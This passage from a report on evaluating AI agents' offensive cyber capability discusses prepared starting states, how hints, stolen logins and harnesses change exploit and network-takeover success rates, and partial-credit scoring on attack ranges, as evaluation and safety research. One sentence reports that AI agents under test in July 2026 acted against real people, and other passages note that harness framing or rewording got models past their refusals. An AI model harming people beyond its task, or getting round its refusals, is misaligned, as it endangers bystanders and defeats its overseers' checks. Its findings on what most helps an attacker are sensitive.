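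Prepared states that are too hard can undermine a certificate based on an agent's failures, and states that are too easy can inflate a reported success rate. Experiments on software tasks show that either problem can occur.

### When a prepared state is easier

A tester's solution is usually correct and tidy, but an agent's own work may not be. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this difference using chains of related bugs, mostly three to a chain, from real software projects. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the correct fixes for all earlier bugs were already in place, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier fixes. GPT-5.5's success rate on the third bug fell from 76% to 28%.

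*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop with larger pieces of software development. Agents scored above 80% on milestones when they started from clean snapshots of the code, but no model scored above 38% when it had to keep building on its own work.

In both experiments the agents carried on after failing a stage, so they were often building on work that was wrong. The milestone method needs the success rate after the earlier stages have gone well, so these results don't show that multiplying success rates from clean states greatly overstates what an agent can do. The share of chains in which a model fixed every bug is more relevant. Jin and colleagues report that it averaged 20% when the model started each stage from correct earlier fixes and 17% when it started from its own, so clean states made the whole chain look only slightly easier. In a few cases the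 models did better on top of their own work, because a correct earlier fix had left something useful behind.

An agent's work can pass the check for one stage and still be a poor base for the next. In a network attack, a tester might provide a stable connection with administrator rights, while the agent's own foothold might have few rights and drop out every few minutes, yet both would pass the first stage.

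A prepared state can also give away information. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a checkpoint may reveal how the task divides into stages or where the agent should look next. An agent that starts inside a particular machine can infer that the machine matters. Stage tests may also allow more total time and retries than one continuous run would. Højmark and colleagues avoided part of this problem by carrying over the number of messages the agent had left.

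### When a prepared state is harder

An agent that starts part-way through a task has no memory of the earlier steps. It may lack information about which passwords have been tried, why a file has changed or which approach has failed.

*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) tested how much this matters by interrupting a coding agent at 181 points across 75 tasks, freezing its files and having a second agent take over. When the second agent received only the files, it ended with a correct solution in 34% to 46% of cases, depending on the model. When it also received the full log of the first agent's work, its success rate rose by 6 to 15 percentage points. The log also cut the number of recorded actions and observations in the median run by more than half. If a stage test limits the number of actions, an agent given only the files will therefore sometimes fail because it runs out of actions.

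The second agents were fairly small open-weight models, and stronger ones might reconstruct the missing history more easily. But GPT-5.4 also did worse without the full history. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) gave it 739 artificial tasks to continue, such as dealing with a customer's order after another agent had updated the address. It met every requirement on 58% of the tasks when it had the full history, and on 45% when it had only the most recent part of the transcript.

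The figure rose to 85% when the researchers told GPT-5.4 the correct state of the task. A tester who briefs the agent can therefore err by leaving out things the agent would have known, or by including so much detail that part of the remaining work may already be done.

Memory does not always help. When Jin and colleagues let the models keep their conversation history from one bug to the next, the average success rate barely changed, from 36.5% to 36.9%. This may be because every bug came with its own description, whereas the agents in *Handoff Debt* had to take over partway through a bug. A long history can even do harm if it is full of mistakes, which an agent avoids by starting fresh. Sinha and colleagues found this harm when they planted wrong totals in a running sum.

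The choice of starting state can greatly change the estimate, even on a small task. In the experiment with ten tasks, the agent passed the first stage of the script task only seven times in 100, and most of that work was poor. Continuing from those seven runs gave the milestone estimate of 0.1%. When the researchers started the second stage from a human-written solution, the estimate rose to 4.3%. The strict success rate in full runs was 1%, so the estimate was too low from the agent's own states and too high from the human solution. However, the true rate is uncertain because only one of the 100 full runs succeeded.

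### An experiment that would separate the two effects

A tester has to vary the clean state and the missing memory separately to find out how much each contributes to a difference in results. In a network attack, the tester could collect runs in which the agent reached a second machine by itself, and save the state of each run at that moment. The agent would then restart from each saved state several times with a full record of its earlier actions and several times without it. The tester would also build a clean version of the same position in each network, and start the agent there with and without a record of how an attacker got in. Time, tokens and instructions would be the same in all runs.

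Comparing runs with and without the record shows the effect of memory, and comparing frozen states with clean ones, given the same kind of record, shows the effect of tidiness. Every condition must use the same networks, because an agent reaches the second machine more often in networks that are easy to attack, and those networks may be easier at the next stage too.

The coding experiments implement parts of this design. Jin and colleagues compared clean states with self-made ones and varied memory in the latter, but they included runs where the earlier fixes had failed. KC and Budathoki varied the record while holding the files fixed, without clean states for comparison.

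Liu and Qian (2026) show in *Reach or Solve?* that freezing and restarting an agent is practical, at least in a simple world. They used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and two versions of a model: one trained on demonstrations, and one then trained further by trial and error. Whenever either version reached a point exactly two actions from success, Liu and Qian copied the state, the history and the number of actions left, and let both versions continue from there. The version trained by trial and error reached such points about six times as often and was also better at finishing from identical ones.

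The researchers then tested a form of the transport assumption directly. They measured how often each version of the agent finished the task from a separate set of states that neither had reached in the main experiment. They used those rates to forecast how much more the better finisher gained in the main experiment when it had also done the first part of the task. The forecast recovered most of the effect. This is encouraging, but the test used a household simulation with a short list of permitted actions, where states can get much less messy than in a company network.

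A check that takes less work is to compare the product of the stage success rates with the success rate in full runs. Peng, Lyu and colleagues propose dividing the product by the full-run rate and reporting the natural logarithm of the result, which they call the horizon residual. If an agent makes each of four repairs 80% of the time, the product is 41%. If it completes all four in 10% of full runs, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.4. A negative residual means the agent succeeded in full runs more often than the stage rates predicted. The scavenger hunt has a residual of −0.7 under outcome scoring, because the agents found routes that the milestones left out.

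The residual doesn't identify a cause, and it can be near zero because two errors cancel. An agent may lose some successes because its own states are messier than the tester's and gain as many by finding other routes. The residual also becomes unusable when full runs almost never succeed, which is when testers most need the milestone method. They can make the comparison on an easier target, such as a network with weaker defences, where the agent sometimes finishes. Applying the result to the hard target then requires another transport assumption, from one network to another.

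## Cyber experiments that vary access, credentials and information

The coding experiments mostly varied the state of an agent's files and its memory of earlier work. Cyber researchers have more often kept the target the same and varied what the agent knows about it. Their longest-running comparison is between one-day and zero-day vulnerabilities in software. A one-day is a publicly known flaw that some users have not patched, so an attacker can read about it. A zero-day is a flaw that the people running the software don't know about. They have no patch to install, and an attacker has to discover the flaw or buy it from someone who has.

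### Known flaws with and without their descriptions

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 known flaws, mostly in web software, with five attempts at each. The agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) at least once when it could read the published description of the flaw, but only one (7%) when it could not. Nine other models exploited none, even with the description.

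Without the description, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. With the description, it succeeded on 40% of single attempts, which would predict about two successes in five cases. With numbers this small, that is hardly different from one. Its 87% success rate with the description would predict about four, but that rate counts any success in five attempts, and an agent that identifies the flaw on only one attempt gets only one chance to exploit it.

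A better harness recovered much of the performance that agents lost without descriptions of the flaws. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) built a team in which a planning agent explored a website and a manager sent in specialists with their own tools and reference documents. They tested it on 14 web flaws published after GPT-4's training cutoff. Without descriptions, the team exploited 42% of the flaws within five attempts, twice the rate of a single GPT-4 agent without descriptions and more than half the rate of a single agent with them. When an attack needed details such as a user account, the researchers included them in the instructions, so only the flaw itself was unknown.

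The evidence from *CVE-Bench*, a set of 40 critical flaws in web applications, is less clear. Published figures differ on whether giving the agent a description of the flaw nearly doubled its success rate or barely changed it. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o in three harnesses, five times on each task. Their results section gives a best success rate of 13% without the description and 25% with it, but their introduction gives 13% as the rate with the description. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which collects published scores on this benchmark, lists the original best rates as 10% without the description and 12.5% with it, and notes that a later audit found problems with the original grading.

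One of the three harnesses, AutoGPT, did better without the description. It found flaws on its own that were easier to exploit than the ones described. A hint can therefore lower a score by directing the agent to a harder target than it would have chosen.

*CyberEvolver* also lists a result from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex (the developer's report on how it tested the model). OpenAI used 34 of the 40 tasks and gave the model neither the description nor the source code. The entries in the list come from different set-ups, so they are not a ranking. OpenAI's run supports a claim about an attacker who knows only the target, but measuring how much the descriptions help would require a matching run that includes them.

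### Benchmarks that grade the information

Newer benchmarks add information in steps. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used 40 flaws that companies had paid rewards for, and gave each agent up to three attempts. At the lowest level of information, the agent had the source code, a running copy of the software and any user logins it needed. The next levels added the general class of the flaw, then the title of the original bug report, and finally the whole report.

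An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 5% of the flaws at the lowest level of information and 67.5% at the highest. OpenAI's o3, in the Codex harness, rose from 12.5% to 47.5%. The level of information therefore also affects which system looks more dangerous, although o3's lead at the lowest level is only three flaws.

At the top level, the agent got more than the report. In one task, it had to delete another customer's project and received the project's identifier, which an outsider could have learned only through a second flaw. Supplying the identifier removed a stage of the attack chain as well as part of the search.

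*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,507 flaws in open-source software to test whether a model can produce an input that makes the program crash. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of the flaws with only the source code and on about 9% when it also had a short description of the flaw. Its success rate rose further when it also received a record of where the program crashes, and again when it received the patch that fixed the flaw.

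Researchers disagree about which of these levels is realistic. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) prefers the short description, because it resembles what a developer has after just receiving a bug report, and treats the crash record and the patch as leaks of the solution. Wang and colleagues consider the patch realistic for an attacker. Attackers routinely study what a released patch changed before everyone has installed it. For claims about attacks on unpatched systems, Wang and colleagues are more convincing, and a test that withholds the patch is too hard.

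*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of this kind. In one condition, an agent received an input that crashes the program and was asked for a fix. In the other, it received only the software and was asked to find a flaw, prove it with a crash and fix it. This is defensive work, but an attacker would also start by finding a flaw. Each run was limited to 90 minutes and, except in one set of runs, $10.

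| Model | Fixes the flaw when given the crashing input | Finds, proves and fixes any flaw | Finds, proves and fixes the intended flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

On a smaller set of tasks, an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, fixed 82.3% of the flaws when given the crashing input but completed the whole job only 19.2% of the time. Shi and colleagues conclude that finding the flaw is the bottleneck. However, some of the difference comes from the cost limit. Without it, the gap between the two tasks for Opus 4.6 halved from 46 to 23 percentage points. An agent with a hint finishes sooner, so a tight budget makes the hint look more valuable than it would be to an attacker who can pay for a longer search.

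Success rates depend heavily on what counts as a success, as the last two columns show. GPT-5.4 found and fixed a flaw in two thirds of its runs, but it was the intended flaw in only about a third of those. An attacker usually doesn't care which flaw gives them access. *CyberGym* counts only the intended flaw, so GPT-4.1's 3.5% understates how often it could find something to exploit.

These results also show that multiplying stage rates can give the wrong overall success rate. GPT-5.4 produced a crash in 67.9% of its runs and fixed the flaw in 97% of those, compared with 87.1% when the researchers supplied the crash. Multiplying 67.9% by 87.1% would have predicted a success rate of 59%, below the actual 65.9%. The flaws that an agent can find are probably also easier to fix. The other two models in the table show the same pattern, but most of the older models did worse on flaws they had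 found themselves, perhaps because the search had used up their budget.

All these tests simulate ignorance by withholding facts about publicly known flaws, but a model may have already seen those facts in training. Shi and colleagues checked for this by comparing success rates on flaws disclosed before and after a model's training data ended. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 19.4% of the older flaws and 18.8% of the newer ones, so memory doesn't seem to have helped it much.

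### From a single flaw to a network

An agent attacking a network has to find the right machine as well as the right flaw. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems, three times each, on 110 flaws in web applications and on eight simulated company networks with 156 machines. Given only a website's address, GPT-5.5 exploited 16.1% of the web flaws. When it was also told which pages were vulnerable and what type of flaw each one had, it exploited 33.0%. For most of the systems, knowing the pages helped more than knowing the type of flaw. Without help, GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the flaws that were two interactions from the front page and 11% of those that were six away.

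In the simulated networks, GPT-5.5 completed 31.7% of the tasks when given only the address of the entry point and 46.3% when also given a map of the network and a list of specific weaknesses. The map alone made little difference to the results of several of the AI systems.

In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on a far larger scale. Their software joined known flaws into chains of three, one in each layer of a network, so that an agent had to get through each flaw to reach the next. They placed each of 287 chains in four networks, with about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible machines, to make a set of 1,148 ranges called RangeBench. Before accepting a range, they had an AI agent complete it with working instructions for each flaw, so every range has at least one route to the end, whereas a real network may have none.

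Four models then attempted every range without those instructions, once in each condition, with a limit of 300 turns and one hour. The first condition gave them the objective and the address of the entry point. The second added a map. The third added the services on the target machines, the known flaw in each one and any credentials the attack required.

| Model | Completed with entry address | Completed with map as well | Completed with services, flaws and credentials as well | Passed the entry point in that last condition |
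|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% | 73.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% | 44.3% |

With everything supplied, between 24.5% (Kimi-K3) and 47.0% (GPT-5.6-Luna) of the runs that got past the entry point failed later. Jiang and colleagues call this a "sustained-compromise gap". The gap is large mainly because there are two more stages to fail after entry. The rates for each stage don't suggest that agents are worse at the later ones. Kimi-K3 passed the entry point 74% of the time, then each of the two later stages 87% of the time. GPT-5.6-Luna passed the entry point 44% of the time, then the second stage about 70% of the time and the third about 76%.

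Runs that get past the entry point come disproportionately from chains that suit the model. This raises the success rates on later machines, so those machines aren't necessarily easier, either. Separating the difficulty of the later flaws from the difficulty of sustaining a long attack would require starting agents from a standard foothold inside the network, which Jiang and colleagues note they did not do.

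In their archive of Kimi-K3's runs, the extra information in the full package helped more after entry than before it. With only the entry address, Kimi-K3 got past the entry point in 46% of runs and completed 33% of those. With the full package, it got past the entry point in 74% of runs and completed 76% of those. A tester who reported only the 76% would be describing only how well the agent moves through a network that someone has already surveyed for it.

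The size of the network mattered less. From the smallest network to the largest, each model's success rate fell by about 10 percentage points, but the median number of tool calls rose by 51% to 74%. For three of the four models, the median run in the largest networks took about an hour, which was the time limit, so a longer limit might have made the drop in success smaller.

With a single run per condition, small differences are unreliable. Jiang and colleagues treat the 287 chains as their sample and calculate a deliberately cautious margin of 16 percentage points for differences between paired results. The gain from adding the services, flaws and credentials exceeds this margin for all four models. The gain from the map and the loss from a larger network are both well within it, although all four models did better with the map and worse on the larger network.

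### A stolen login

In 2026, the US consulting firm Booz Allen published a Cyber Weapon Index that varied only whether models had an employee's stolen login. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes how 18 American and Chinese models attacked a defended company network under both conditions. The aim was to control the domain, the system that governs all the accounts and computers on the network. The firm tested each model more than once in each condition but does not say how many times.

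With the stolen login, Anthropic's Claude Mythos took control of the domain in every attempt. It was also the only model to take control from outside without a login. Grok-4.5, Muse Spark 1.1 and GLM-5.2 also took control of the domain, so they must have done it with the login. The login therefore raised the number of models that could take over this network from one to four.

The published scores don't show this because they combine results with and without the login. Booz Allen divides the attack into seven stages, which it calls the kill chain, and gives one overall score for progress through them.

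| Model | Furthest stage listed | Kill-chain score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | Control of the domain | 86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Moving to other machines | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Obtaining credentials | 50 |
| GLM-5.2 | Control of the domain | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Moving to other machines | 34 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Obtaining credentials | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Getting in | 34 |

Claude Opus 4.8 stalled at obtaining credentials but scored higher than GLM-5.2, which took over the domain. Three models that stalled at different stages all scored 34. Booz Allen doesn't publish the full formula, but a simple average can produce this kind of reversal. Suppose one model passes four of the seven stages both with and without a login, for an average of 57%. Another passes all seven with a login and none without, for an average of 50%. The second model scores lower, even though only it can take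 over the network for anyone who buys a login. A separate score for each condition would have shown this difference.

The index then averages the kill-chain score with a score for finding flaws in compiled software, but Booz Allen's account of that second test is inconsistent. Booz Allen states that all nine "frontier API models" scored zero on a real, previously unseen flaw, but in the same paragraph states that Anthropic's frontier models identified the flaw and that Claude Mythos could exploit it. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* suggests that the zero describes the scoring rather than every attempt. Alternatively, the nine models may not have included Anthropic's.

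The easier half of the test, which used a flaw that Booz Allen had planted, has a similar problem. The firm writes that models of every kind scored near the maximum on it, yet eight of the 18 models have an overall flaw-finding score of zero. Until the firm publishes the separate results, the kill-chain half of the index is more useful.

Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in alarming results. The Next Web points out that the company released the index alongside a product for disrupting autonomous attacks, together with a claim that its countermeasures cut attackers' success by more than 95%. That is a reason to want the number of runs and the raw scores, though it doesn't make the comparison between conditions wrong.

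### The harness as a supplied condition

To measure what each model could do alone, Booz Allen gave it only a machine on which to type commands, with no harness. It then reports that Claude Sonnet with an attack harness "rivaled" Claude Mythos. Booz Allen gives no score for that combination, doesn't state whether it had the stolen login, and doesn't report repeating the flaw-finding test, which makes up half of the index. The Next Web's calculation that the harness closed a 67-point gap, from Claude Sonnet 5's index score of 13 to Mythos's 80, is therefore more exact than the evidence supports.

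Studies that test the same model in two harnesses find large but uneven effects. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, o3 fixed 90% of the flaws when it ran in OpenAI's Codex harness and 35% when it ran in a simpler one. The difference was much smaller when o3 had to exploit flaws using a full report, at 47.5% against 37.5%. Shi and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 both found and fixed a flaw 10.6% of the time in Anthropic's own harness and 5.4% of the time in OpenHands, an open-source one. OpenHands used up its budget sooner because it often read whole files where Anthropic's harness searched for the relevant lines.

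An attacker can also run several harnesses. Wang and colleagues found that four harnesses gave GPT-4.1 similar success rates on *CyberGym* but succeeded on different flaws. Together they solved 18.4% of the flaws, nearly twice as many as the best one alone. A specialist harness does not guarantee success, however. Liu and colleagues tried a penetration-testing harness on network tasks that all six of their systems had failed, and it failed too.

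The harness and its instructions also affect whether a model attempts the task. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, o3 refused 14.1% of the time in Codex and 0.37% of the time in the simpler harness, whose instructions described the user as a cybersecurity expert looking for bugs. Booz Allen found that a general OpenAI model refused a task that called for stealth, while a version tuned for cyber work carried it out. Testers also score refusals differently. Liu and colleagues excluded 12 refusals by Claude Opus 4.7 from its success rate, whereas RangeBench counts refusals as failures. Counting them as failures is risky when the aim is to rule out a capability, because different wording may be enough to get the model to try.

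### What a real attacker could get cheaply

Anyone can read published vulnerability descriptions and patches, so success rates measured with them are the right ones to use for attacks on systems whose owners are slow to update. The same is true of source code for open-source software. A harness may take skill to build, but it is easy to copy, and Fang and colleagues wrote their whole agent in 91 lines of code.

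An attacker can replace some hints with computing time. There are fewer than 1,000 recognised classes of software flaw, so an agent that does better when it knows the class could try each one in turn. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the agents together found flaws worth $18,705 in rewards when they knew the class and $9,700 when they didn't. Trying every class could multiply the cost several hundred times, which a state might be able to afford but a petty criminal might not.

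Supplying a network map hardly biases the result, since a map made little difference in either network experiment. Supplying a login matters much more. Anyone can register as a customer of many web services, so an ordinary user account is often a fair starting condition. An employee's login takes money or effort to get, but intruders use stolen ones, so a claim that rules out a dangerous capability needs a test with an employee's login.

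Finding an undisclosed flaw is usually the hardest step. If a model is given the flaw's location, or an input that triggers it, its success rate applies to an attacker who can buy such discoveries but is weak evidence about one who can't.

RangeBench's full package includes both credentials and a list of which machine has which flaw. An attacker might buy some of the credentials, but would normally have to explore the network to learn the flaws. Jiang and colleagues could rerun the ranges with only the credentials, and then with only the list, to see which produced the gain. If it was mostly the credentials, Kimi-K3's 55.7% is a reasonable estimate for an attacker who can buy them. If it was mostly the list, that figure applies to someone with inside knowledge, and the 20.1% the model achieved with the map alone is a better estimate for everyone else.

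## Scoring partial progress in simulated attacks

A pass/fail score doesn't show how far a failed run got. When Kimi-K3 was given only the entry address on RangeBench, more than a third of its failures came after it had broken into the network. Many testers therefore give partial credit for the stages a failed run completed. They calculate this credit in different ways, and the choice of method can reverse the ranking of two agents.

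### The same three runs under four scores

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents reverse-engineer software, or work out what a compiled program does without its source code. In each challenge, the agent must recover a short hidden text called a flag. The paper divides the work into eight stages: (1) identify the type of file, (2) map the program's structure, (3) follow its logic, (4) recognise the central algorithm, (5) name that algorithm, (6) work out what a correct input must look like, (7) write code that finds such an input, and (8) produce the flag. Its worked example compares three runs. The last column adds the furthest stage reached, a measure Booz Allen lists for each model in its seven-stage Cyber Weapon Index.

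| Run | Stages reached | Recovered the flag | Stages reached in any order | Longest unbroken run from stage 1 | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | No | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 |
| B | 1, 3, 4 | No | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 4 |
| C | 1, 2, 7, 8 | Yes | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 |

Run C skipped half the stages but is the only run that succeeded, so an attacker would always choose it. Counting completed stages in any order ties C with run A, which failed, and counting the longest unbroken sequence of stages ranks C below A. Scoring by the furthest stage reached ranks C first, but it doesn't show that C skipped stages in the middle, and it gives A and B the same score.

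If every stage were necessary, no run could reach stage 7 without passing stages 3 to 6, and the three partial scores would always be equal. A gap between them is therefore a sign that runs can skip some of the stages on the tester's list. This matters for rule-out claims, because failing at a stage that other runs skip does not show that the model is unable to complete the attack.

Sometimes a stage looks skipped because the tester failed to detect it. Fixed rules can confirm most of the mechanical stages in *Reveree* from the commands the agent ran. For the four stages that require understanding (3 to 6), a language model reads the run without knowing whether it succeeded, and gives credit only where it can quote evidence. A team member with eight years' experience of reverse engineering labelled 15 runs by hand and agreed with 53 of the model's 60 verdicts on those stages. In six of the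 seven disagreements, the model had withheld credit that the expert gave. Four of those six came from one successful run, in which the model credited none of the four middle stages, so its verdicts would make that run look like run C.

An agent can also skip the intermediate stages because it remembers the answer. Benkraouda and colleagues found that models could reproduce flags from one of their two challenge collections when given only the challenge description. A remembered flag earns full marks when only the final goal is scored, but it is no evidence that the model could analyse a new program. A record of the stages completed corrects the final score by showing that the agent skipped the analysis.

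In the full experiment, nine Anthropic and OpenAI models attempted 88 challenges. Claude Opus 4.7 recovered the flag most often, in 62% of runs, but ranked seventh by average share of stages reached, with 56%. An OpenAI Codex model had the highest average share of stages reached, 62%, but recovered the flag least often, in 45% of runs. The other seven models ranked in roughly the same order on both scores. The average share of stages also separates the models poorly, because all nine scored between 54% and 62%.

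Codex gave up in 98% of its failed runs, but a more persistent harness probably wouldn't have prevented most of those failures. When the researchers told it to keep going, it solved only 15% of the challenges it had failed. It seems to have performed the separate operations well but struggled to turn them into an answer.

### Quality scores are not probabilities

Some benchmarks grade the quality of an agent's work at each stage instead of recording whether it passed. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) has 346 tasks built around 12 simulated web systems with known attack chains of two to five actions. It divides an attack into six stages, but fixed tools carry out the first, reconnaissance, so every model starts from the same profile of the target. The benchmark therefore does not measure how well a model does reconnaissance.

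In the stage tests, the model receives the experts' correct output from the stage before, which makes each test a prepared state.

| Stage | What the score measures | Average of nine models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather possible weaknesses | Overlap with the experts' list | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Discard those that cannot apply | Overlap with the experts' shortlist | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Decide what to attack next | Agreement with the experts' priorities | 0.25 | 0.27 |
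| Write the exploit | Share of exploits that achieve their purpose | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Repair a broken exploit | Share of broken exploits made to run | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |

To test whole attacks, Yang and colleagues ran each system three times on each target, for 36 runs per system, with GPT-4o in every system that used a language model. The two best automated pipelines each completed 31% of the attacks, and one of them only ran the stages in order. PentestAgent and VulnBot, two autonomous agents designed for this work, completed 3% and 6%, or one and two runs. Nuclei, a conventional scanner with no language model, did better than both at 11%. A system called PentestGPT completed 39% when human experts carried out its suggestions and 31% when software did.

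Multiplying GPT-4o's scores on the first four stages gives a predicted completion rate of about 2%, but the pipeline that ran those stages in order completed 31% of attacks. Three of those four scores are not probabilities, although they look like them because the stage scores mostly lie between 0 and 1.

The overlap score for gathering weaknesses is the number of weaknesses on both the model's list and the experts' list, divided by the number on at least one of them. A model that finds everything the experts found, plus an equal number of false leads, scores 0.5, though the false leads may only slow the attack. A model that finds nine of the experts' ten weaknesses and lists no false leads scores 0.9, but its attack fails if the tenth was the only way in.

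The score for deciding what to attack next is even less like a probability. It multiplies a rank correlation by the overlap between the model's top choices and the experts'. Suppose the experts rank five weaknesses from best to worst. If a model ranks the same one first but reverses the order of the other four, the rank correlation is zero, and so is the score, even though the model would attack the right weakness first. With a longer list, the score can be negative.

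The exploit score is a real success rate, but it applies to one exploit at a time, and the pipeline can repair an exploit that fails to run. The repair score only measures whether the repaired code runs without errors, which it can do even if the exploit achieves nothing.

A second experiment shows more clearly what each stage contributes. Yang and colleagues kept the pipeline that ran the stages in order, replaced its output with the experts' answers at one more stage each time, and measured how many attacks were completed. The success rate rose from 31% to 50% with a correct list of weaknesses, to 53% when the filtering was also correct, and to 67% when the priorities were correct too. In the remaining third of the runs, the agent knew what to attack and in what order, so it must have failed at exploitation itself.

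These gains depend on the order of the replacements, because good priorities might help an agent much less if it is working from a bad list. The step from 50% to 53% is also a difference of only one run out of 36. But the design shows how many more attacks would succeed if the agent were better at a given stage, which the stage scores do not show.

All nine models were released in 2025 or earlier, so none of these success rates is for a current agent. But the objection to multiplying the scores applies to any model.

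### Scoring the break-in and the spread separately

AgentCyberRange, the benchmark from Liu and colleagues, has one set of tasks for breaking into web applications and another for spreading through company networks. Without hints, GPT-5.5's success rate was 16.1% on the web tasks and 31.7% on the network tasks. These rates don't show that spreading is easier than breaking in. Their product, about 5%, is also not a valid estimate of how often GPT-5.5 would complete both stages.

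The 16.1% is the share of all 110 known flaws that the agent exploited in an average attempt, but an attacker rarely needs more than one or two flaws per target. Over three attempts, GPT-5.5 exploited at least one flaw in 12 of the 15 applications. Not all of those flaws would give an attacker a foothold, but the chance of getting into an application could still be far above 16%. The network tasks also start from outside, with the address of an entry machine that the agent has to break into, so the 31.7% already includes a break-in.

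On the network tasks, the verifier checks for marker files that the agent can place only on machines it controls, and separately checks for full administrator rights. Agents can therefore earn credit for stages completed in any order. The average score hides large differences between networks. The best agents took over almost everything in some networks but got no further than the entry point in others. Agents can also spend most of their effort on machines that earn no credit, because 113 of the 156 machines are decoys with no part in the attack.

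A marker records that the agent took over a machine, but not whether it found what it needs for the next stage. In one network, the attacker was meant to take over the server hosting a company wiki, search the wiki for passwords, use them to read the company's source code, and find a new flaw in that code. The agents earned credit for taking over the server, but they never searched the wiki properly, so they were no closer to the next stage.

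The web tasks have the opposite problem. Some real successes earn no credit because the verifier counts only flaws on the benchmark's list. GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for building AI image workflows, that let it write files where it should not have been able to. This added nothing to its score, although a real attacker might have valued it more than any flaw on the list.

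### When most runs stop early

The Last Ones is a simulated attack that starts with network access and runs from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps over ten runs and reached the end in three of them.

Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, which leaves about 124 for the other seven runs, or just under 18 each. Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished, averaged 16, so Mythos Preview got only a little further than the older model when it failed. About four fifths of Mythos Preview's six-step lead in the average came from its three complete runs.

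The average hides this split. Publishing the number of steps completed in each run would show it with no extra work, and would also show whether the failed runs stopped at the same obstacle or at different points.

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a later version from the same model's training). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, while GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, the newer one would still get at least six of the nine successes in their 20 combined runs almost one time in five. The results on the second range are harder to attribute to chance.

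On the second range, Cooling Tower, the early checkpoint got stuck in the office network before it reached the industrial control systems. Giving a run a zero for a stage it never reached treats a stage it didn't attempt as one it failed.

The newer checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs, so it can handle the industrial part at least some of the time. Its success rate on that part was between 30%, if all ten runs reached it, and 100%, if only three did. The result doesn't show whether the earlier checkpoint lacked the industrial skill or only the skill to reach that part.

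Testers can separate these possibilities by reporting how many runs reached each stage and how many of those passed it. When hardly any runs reach a stage, testers can start some runs from a prepared state inside the industrial network. This again raises the question of whether the prepared state resembles one the agent would reach by itself, but an imperfect measurement of the industrial skill is better than none.

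### Ranges without defenders

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no defenders, which affects partial credit as well as the final result. A step earns the same point whether the agent took it quietly or in a way that would have alerted a security team. On a defended network, the noisy step might end the attack three stages later, so a pass rate from an undefended range can be too high for every later stage.

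After the first Mythos Preview results in April 2026, AISI planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. It has since built harder ranges, but even the hardest so far, Zero Energy, had no security team watching the network. In July 2026, while AISI was comparing an old range with a new one over 122 runs by seven models, its agents acted against real people.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, while GPT-6 Astra solved 11 and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra's result is strong evidence of a high success rate on this range, since an agent with a 78% success rate would solve all 12 only about 5% of the time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost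 about $50 in computing. At that price, an attacker could afford many failures. The set-up error described earlier, which gave the agents a head start, applies to these results too.

Irregular's tests of separate skills suggest why defenders might matter here. The two models succeeded at almost the same rate on tasks that involve evading detection, 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52% for GPT-6 Astra. Yet on Zero Energy, where no defenders were looking for the attacker, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run and GPT-6 Astra solved every completed one. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. I expect the gap between the two models would be smaller on a network with a competent security team, though no published AISI range result tests this.

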